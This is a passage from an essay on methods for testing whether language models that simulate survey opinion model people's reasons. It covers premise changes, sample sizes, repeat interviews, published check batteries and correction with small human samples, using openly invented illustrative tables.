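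Gong and colleagues also predicted the model's errors from the group and the text of the question. Their predictions explained about half of the variation in errors on questions they had left out of the calculation. Researchers could use such estimates to decide in advance which of the model's answers to distrust, but the estimates would be less reliable for topics unlike those of the 84 questions. The survey results came out seven months before the model's training data ended, so some of them may have been in that data. The study also compares two ways of prompting only with each other, so it doesn't show whether either predicts better than reusing the answers to the most similar earlier question.

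Errors in the predicted average opinion were largest for very conservative groups. Pew Research Center similarly notes that simulations reproduce Republican views less accurately than Democratic ones.

### Who is to blame for a break-in

British pollsters have already asked who is to blame when an AI agent breaks into a firm's systems, so a new question has to describe a different case. For example, the agent could break in during a test, even though the AI company had taken every precaution that independent inspectors required.

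YouGov's results are useful here because age groups blamed the company almost equally, possibly for different reasons. Some people may think the company was careless, while others may think a company must answer for whatever its products do. Some people plausibly hold the second view, since 64% of Britons told YouGov that companies should be legally liable for damage caused by their AI. In the following illustration, the 56% is close to YouGov's result for each age group, but the division by reasons is invented.

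| | Britons under 50 | Britons over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly blame the AI company | 56% | 56% |
| of which: it was careless | 40 | 16 |
| of which: companies answer for their products | 16 | 40 |
| Blame it after every precaution, predicted from reasons | 16% | 40% |
| Blame it after every precaution, predicted from the earlier question | 56% | 56% |

A model that had learned only that precautions reduce blame would predict the same fall in both groups, so it would also miss the 24-point gap.

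People who stop blaming the company must choose another answer. In YouGov's poll, 21% of people over 65 mainly blamed individual researchers or engineers, compared with 10% to 14% in the other age groups. A model that only matches answer frequencies might therefore move many older people's answers from the company to its engineers. But if the engineers followed the rules too, people who care about carelessness have little reason to blame them, and more of these people might choose the inspectors or nobody. Asking for predictions for every answer would therefore also test whether a model uses the group's reasons.

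### Whether to shut down a system that asks to stay on

No known poll asks whether a company may shut down an AI system that asks it not to, although a long questionnaire such as AIMS might include a similar question. The lack of a known poll makes this question a better candidate for a new topic.

Vegetarians and meat-eaters are useful groups here because their answers about animals differ widely. The next example assumes that most vegetarians object to killing animals because animals can suffer, and that most people doubt a present-day AI system can suffer, even if it produces a plea. All the percentages are invented.

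| Share who say it is wrong | Vegetarians | Meat-eaters |
|---|---|---|
| To kill a healthy farm animal (earlier question) | 80% | 20% |
| To shut down the system, predicted from the earlier question | 80% | 20% |
| To shut down the system, predicted from reasons | 25% | 15% |
| To shut it down if scientists had proved that it can suffer, predicted from reasons | 70% | 30% |

On the ordinary question, the borrowed answers give a 60-point gap and the reasons give a 10-point gap. If researchers add that the system can suffer, the gap predicted from reasons grows to 40 points, and the borrowed answers are off by only 10 points in each group. Researchers need to ask both versions, because with only the suffering version they might conclude that a model had accounted for vegetarians' concern about suffering when it had simply treated the AI system as an animal.

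The assumptions behind these numbers may be wrong. Some vegetarians avoid meat for their health or the climate, and proof of suffering would matter less to them. The system's request might also persuade some people that it has experiences. Agnew reports that 49.5% of participants in one Global Dialogue would find an AI discussing its own goals, motivations or intentions convincing evidence of consciousness. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) notes that people grant more moral consideration to AI with subjective experience than to AI in general, but that the increase is smaller than one might expect, so a rise from 25% to 70% could be far too large.

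### How many people the groups need

If half of a group gives an answer, the standard error of that share in a sample of *n* people is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

The margin of error is about twice as large, and larger again for a comparison of two groups.

| People in each group | Standard error (points) | Margin of error (points) | Margin for the gap between two groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
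| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

A survey with 200 people per group can't test a predicted 5-point gap, such as the one between the parties on strict AI regulation. Even with 1,000 per group, that gap barely exceeds the margin of error. The 24-point gap on blame would be easy to detect with 200 per group. If only half of those who blamed the company for carelessness changed their minds, the gap would shrink to 12 points, close to the smallest that a survey of that size can detect.

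Vegetarians are hard to survey because there are few of them. In the representative AIMS sample of 1,099 people, about 33 (3%) were vegetarian or vegan, so their answers would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The Sentience Institute also surveyed 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, and about 90 of them were vegetarian or vegan.

Recruiting more vegetarians on Prolific would reduce the margin of error but could bias the results. In the Prolific sample, 57% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% in the representative sample. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items, and differences in traits such as age, income and politics did not reliably explain the gaps, so weighting the Prolific answers by such traits would probably not remove the bias.

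### Opinions that people have not formed yet

Many people have no settled opinion on these matters. In the September poll reported by The Straits Times, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% said a positive one, while the other half were unsure or didn't answer. The think tank ITIF (2026) found in February that 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about a much-discussed dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War.

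Other people have mixed opinions. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77.3% of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 69.6% agreed that they felt worried about the risks, so at least 46.9% must have agreed with both. These people might answer a new question differently depending on whether they thought of a benefit or a risk first.

Researchers should therefore ask the same people twice, perhaps two weeks apart. Suppose that everyone with an opinion on the shutdown repeats it, that everyone else guesses, and that 20% of people change their answer. Since a guesser has an even chance of giving the same answer again, 40% of the sample must be guessing. This has a large effect on the version of the question in which the system can suffer:

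| Share who say the shutdown is wrong | Vegetarians | Meat-eaters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with an opinion | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Everyone, if 40% guess | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| People who gave the same answer twice | 65% | 35% | 30 points |

A model that correctly represented the reasons of people with opinions would seem to overestimate the gap by 16 points. Leaving out everyone who changed their answer recovers only part of the difference, because half of the guessers repeat their answer by chance. Real respondents may also guess unevenly. If unsure people tend to choose the answer that sounds kinder, the totals would shift toward that answer instead of toward 50%.

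The registered prediction also has to state whether it covers people with no opinion, because the AIMS survey leaves "no opinion" answers out when it calculates agreement. If 40% of people agreed with a ban, 20% disagreed and 40% had no opinion, AIMS would report 67% agreement. A model that correctly predicted that 40% of all adults agreed would seem to be off by 27 points.

The first interview may lead people to think about the question and form an opinion, which could change their answers in the second. News about AI between the interviews could also change their minds. Interviewing a second group only at the later date would help separate these effects. If their answers match the original group's repeat answers but differ from that group's first answers, the news is a more likely cause than the first interview.

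## What the tests share, where they differ, and what a combined test needs

None of the tests described so far rules out every rival explanation of a correct prediction. The model might recall published results, reuse the answers to a similarly worded question, rely on demographic averages, or apply a learned pattern of how experiments turn out. Most of the tests change one thing, such as a fact, a wording or an identity, and compare the change in the model's predictions with the change in people's answers. The table shows what passing each test would rule out if researchers use the controls described earlier.

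| Test | A pass rules out | Human answers needed | More informative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null baselines | Similar wording, demographic averages | Earlier answers to the same or similar questions | Failure |
| Small edits to the moral facts | Similar wording | Ratings of both versions | Failure |
| Premise change, compared across groups | Similar wording, demographic averages, simple scripts | Each group's answers to the ordinary, changed and control questions | Pass |
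| Average effects of new information | Demographic averages, and recall if the results are unpublished | A randomized experiment | Neither alone |
| Framing effects and neutral paraphrases | None of the four, only sensitivity to any change of form | Answers to both wordings of each pair | Failure on the paraphrases |
| Groups with several traits | Demographic averages, but only if the traits bring conflicting reasons | Extra members of small subgroups | Failure |
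| Swapped rationales | Demographic averages | Each group's answers to several unpublished questions | Pass |
| Registered predictions | Recall | A new survey | Neither alone |
| New moral questions | Recall, similar wording | A new survey, ideally with two interviews per person | Pass |

Failing a test is more informative when a model that only matches answer frequencies can pass it easily, for example by adding up the averages for single traits. Passing is more informative when a model with the right reasons could still fail, for example because it has the wrong figure for how many Republicans believe in deterrence.

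Passing several tests may provide no more evidence than passing one. Suppose models with the right reasons always pass each of three tests, while a third of models that only match frequencies pass any given test. If the frequency-matching models pass each test independently, only one in 27 will pass all three, so three passes multiply the odds in favor of reasons by 27. But if the same third pass every test because they have learned a script that works on all of them, three passes multiply the odds by only 3. A combined test therefore needs parts that rule out different rival explanations.

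Many published studies use several checks without meeting this condition. Hullman and colleagues reviewed how researchers validate simulations. Some researchers compare the direction or size of effects with human results, and others measure how accurately a model predicts individual answers. They also ask people to tell simulated answers from real ones, compare the answers with economic theory, or have experts judge whether they look plausible. A model that had learned typical answers and findings could do well on most of these checks.

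### A published battery of quality checks

In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (2026), Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour applied a set of quality checks to nine language models, and none passed them all. The checks need few or no human answers, so organizations could use them to decide whether a simulation is worth a large human survey.

The models used a six-point scale to rate how harmful 160 claims would be to particular groups, answering as a man, a woman and an average person. The claims covered divisive topics such as abortion and less divisive ones such as sports, and included statements like "A circle is round" that nobody should find harmful.

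| Check | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak consistency | Put the average person's rating between the man's and the woman's on at least 80% of a topic's claims | 12 of 96 cases passed |
| Strong consistency | Mix the man's and the woman's ratings in the same proportion on every claim in a topic | 19 of 96 cases passed |
| Common-sense expectations | Show no gender gap on the obvious statements and a clear one on abortion | No model did both |
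| Small human survey | Match the gender gaps in about 1,600 human ratings | Every model differed significantly on at least four of ten topics |

The 96 cases combine six of the models with four divisive topics and four ways of asking for an average opinion. Both consistency checks use the same equation:

average rating = *q* × man's rating + (1 − *q*) × woman's rating

If the man's rating is 2 and the woman's is 4, no share *q* between 0 and 1 can produce an average of 5, so at least one of the three ratings must be wrong. The strong check also requires the same *q* for every claim. If *q* were 0.5 for one claim and 0.1 for the next, the "average person" would come from a half-male population for the first claim and a mostly female one for the second.

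The models failed the common-sense check in different ways. GPT-4 and Mistral Large correctly showed no significant gap on the obvious statements, but they showed none on abortion either. Six other models showed a gap on both. GPT-5-mini got both wrong, although its gap on the obvious statements was only 0.11 points, too small to matter much in practice. According to the published figures, women in the human survey rated the abortion claims about 1.8 points more harmful than men. The gap was 3.42 points for an early version of GPT-3.5 and 0.07 for GPT-4.

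The checks also affect one another. If a model gives men and women nearly the same rating, the average person's rating has to fall in a very narrow range to be consistent, and random variation can push it out. Some ratings averaged as few as ten answers, so gender gaps that were too small may have caused part of the inconsistency.

Neumann and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on human averages for 40 claims. On the remaining claims, it met the two common-sense expectations and matched the human gender gaps on every topic, but it passed the strong consistency check on only a quarter of topics. A model can therefore match the gaps between groups and still give inconsistent answers.

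The battery can detect inaccurate frequency-matching, but it can't distinguish accurate frequency-matching from reason-modeling, because a table of real survey averages for men, women and the whole population would pass every check.

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in an earlier version of *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, also checked whether answers stayed stable when a company updated its model. When GPT-3.5 answered as a man, its ratings of abortion claims changed by 1.25 points on average between the June and November 2023 versions, while its ratings as a woman hardly changed. Updating a model doesn't change men's reasons, so at least one version was wrong about men. In the same version of the paper, they warn against training models to pass the checks, because a model could then meet these necessary conditions without simulating opinions any better.

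### Whether any set of tests could be enough

On one view, a model that matched people's answers under every possible set of facts, in every wording and for every group, would in effect be a model of their reasons. This is true by definition if modeling reasons means making predictions that change when a group's considerations change.

The opposing view is that nobody can run every test, and that learned patterns can explain any finite set of results. Ten true-or-false facts give 1,024 versions of a single question. A survey that covers 60 of those versions leaves 964 on which the model might be wrong.

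Evidence about language models gives this second view some support. If a person can define "metaphor", we expect them to recognize one in a text. Hullman and colleagues point out that models frequently pass one test of a concept and fail another that anyone who understood it would find easy. So our experience with people is a poor guide to how a model that passes a few tests will do on others.

Random sampling resolves part of the dispute. If researchers draw the 60 versions at random from the 1,024 and the model passes on all of them, they can be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than about 5% of the full list (3 divided by the number of tests, a standard approximation). This holds whether the model uses reasons or patterns. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar approach to economic games, in which researchers list every combination of features such as the number of players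 and test a random selection. But with 300 respondents per town for each version, the kidney study would need 36,000 people, and the result would still cover only the ten facts on the list.

**Structural and reduced-form models.** Economists similarly distinguish reduced-form models, which record how economic quantities have moved together, from structural models, which describe the decisions behind those movements. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lucas Critique*, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that reduced-form models can't provide useful information about alternative policies, because the structure of the economy changes when policy does. The classic example is the Phillips curve, in which inflation was high when unemployment was low. A government that raised inflation to create jobs would be disappointed, because workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and adjust their wages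 and prices.

A frequency-matcher is like a reduced-form model, which can fail when policy changes. The 60% opposition in Alder holds under the old facts, and barring poor sellers from the scheme changes those facts, much as a new policy would. A premise change is therefore a better test of reasons than a survey about familiar facts, even a new survey.

The comparison also shows how a correct model of reasons could fail. Structural models assume that the rules behind people's decisions stay the same. If a public debate about kidney payments led people in Birch to worry about exploitation for the first time, a correct model of their earlier reasons would predict their answers wrongly.

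In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) criticizes the assumption in statistics that models which explain well must also predict well. With opinion models, it is tempting to assume the reverse, that a model which predicts well must have captured the explanation.

Philosophers of science distinguish the results a theory predicts from those it only accommodates, which scientists already had when they built the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that accommodation is a bad method only when scientists fail to guard against overfitting, which means fitting a theory to accidental features of the data.

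If they are right, registering predictions before a survey has no special power, because researchers can also guard against overfitting by adjusting a prompt on one half of an old survey and scoring it on the other half. But the language model may have been trained on the second half, so predicting a future survey is still safer.

Registration and premise changes therefore protect against different mistakes. The Baltimore study registered its predictions but mostly asked about everyday life. Gallup's deterrence question changed a fact, but its results are well known. A combined test needs both a changed fact and a result nobody has seen.

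### Correcting a model with a small human sample

Researchers who only want an accurate percentage can avoid the dispute. They put the question to a small random sample of people, measure the model's error on that sample, and use it to correct the prediction for the whole population:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for everyone) + average in the sample of (human answer − λ × prediction)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on the model.

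Suppose a frequency-matcher still predicts 60% opposition in Alder after the scheme bars poor sellers. In a random sample of 100 residents, the model predicts that 60 oppose the scheme, but 12 do. If λ is 1, the estimate is 60 + (12 − 60) = 12%. This is close to the true 10%, even though the model didn't represent anyone's reasons.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of correction on three questions, about food intake, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, its four methods of simulating answers with small models had average errors of 35% to 86% of the true value. With 100 human answers and a λ chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, the average errors were about 3% to 5%.

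Most of this accuracy came from the human answers. The average answer of 100 randomly chosen people already has no systematic error, and the typical values of λ were only 0.05 to 0.3, so the simulations had little weight in the estimates. A model can add precision. In the best case, combining simulations with 100 human answers gave an estimate as precise as one from 114 people. When Krsteski and colleagues set λ to 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 human answers alone.

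The gain was similarly small for moral dilemmas. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, the estimates were at most as precise as those from 11,275 human decisions.

With a very large simulated sample and the best λ, *n* human answers are worth

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

answers, where *r* is the correlation between the model's predictions and individual people's answers. A gain of 14% corresponds to a correlation of about .35, and doubling the value of the sample would take .71. A model could represent a group's reasons perfectly and still add little precision, if it couldn't tell which members held which reason.

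The correction is still worth having because an uncorrected simulation can distort comparisons between groups even when its average error is low. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model classified 90% of cases correctly, but the 95% confidence intervals based on its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Correcting an average does not improve the individual simulated answers, and it can make the estimate for a subgroup worse. In the food survey, the correction reduced the error for six of the seven subgroups that Krsteski and colleagues report, but raised the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human answers to measure a model's error still need the model.

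### Cases in which nobody can supply the answers

The correction also requires human answers to the question being corrected, because a model's error may differ from one question to another. On the ordinary kidney question, the frequency-matcher is right in both towns, so the measured correction is zero. Applying that correction to the changed scheme would leave the prediction for Alder 50 points too high.

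Researchers can't collect the answers to some questions. They can't interview the public of 1950, or find out today how people will judge a technology after living with it for ten years. They could ask people to imagine those ten years, but people might be wrong about how they would react. Other questions would require an unethical experiment or reveal a company's secrets.

In such cases, researchers have to trust the model's prediction, so it matters whether the model would respond correctly to new circumstances. They can only test this on similar questions that people can answer.

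### A test that combines the designs

For the kidney example, a combined test would start with a separate survey of people's reasons, to find two towns with the same overall opinion but different objections. The researchers would then write several versions of the question and register the predictions of the model and the null baselines. They would survey new respondents only after registering these predictions, and would assign each respondent a version at random.

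The table below assumes that people who worry about exploitation would object just as much to paying poor people to join equally risky drug trials. The last column shows the output of a script that lowers opposition by 30 points for each relevant change.

| Version | Alder, from reasons | Birch, from reasons | Both towns, from the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 60% | 60% | 60% |
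| The same question in other words | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| With an irrelevant new fact | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The scheme bars poor sellers | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| It pays for drug trials instead of kidneys | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Both changes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that carries over answers from the original wording would predict 60% throughout. The script would be off by 20 points in each town when only one fact changes, and a model that always expects more opposition in Birch would be wrong about drug trials.

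The test needs 3,600 respondents, with 300 people per town for each version. That is enough to detect the 40-point differences between the towns. Real groups are rarely so neatly divided, so researchers would usually need larger samples to detect smaller differences.

If the researchers want to predict opinion in 2040, they could run this test on the closest questions that people can answer today. To rely on the result, they would also have to assume that people's current reasons will still matter to them in 2040.
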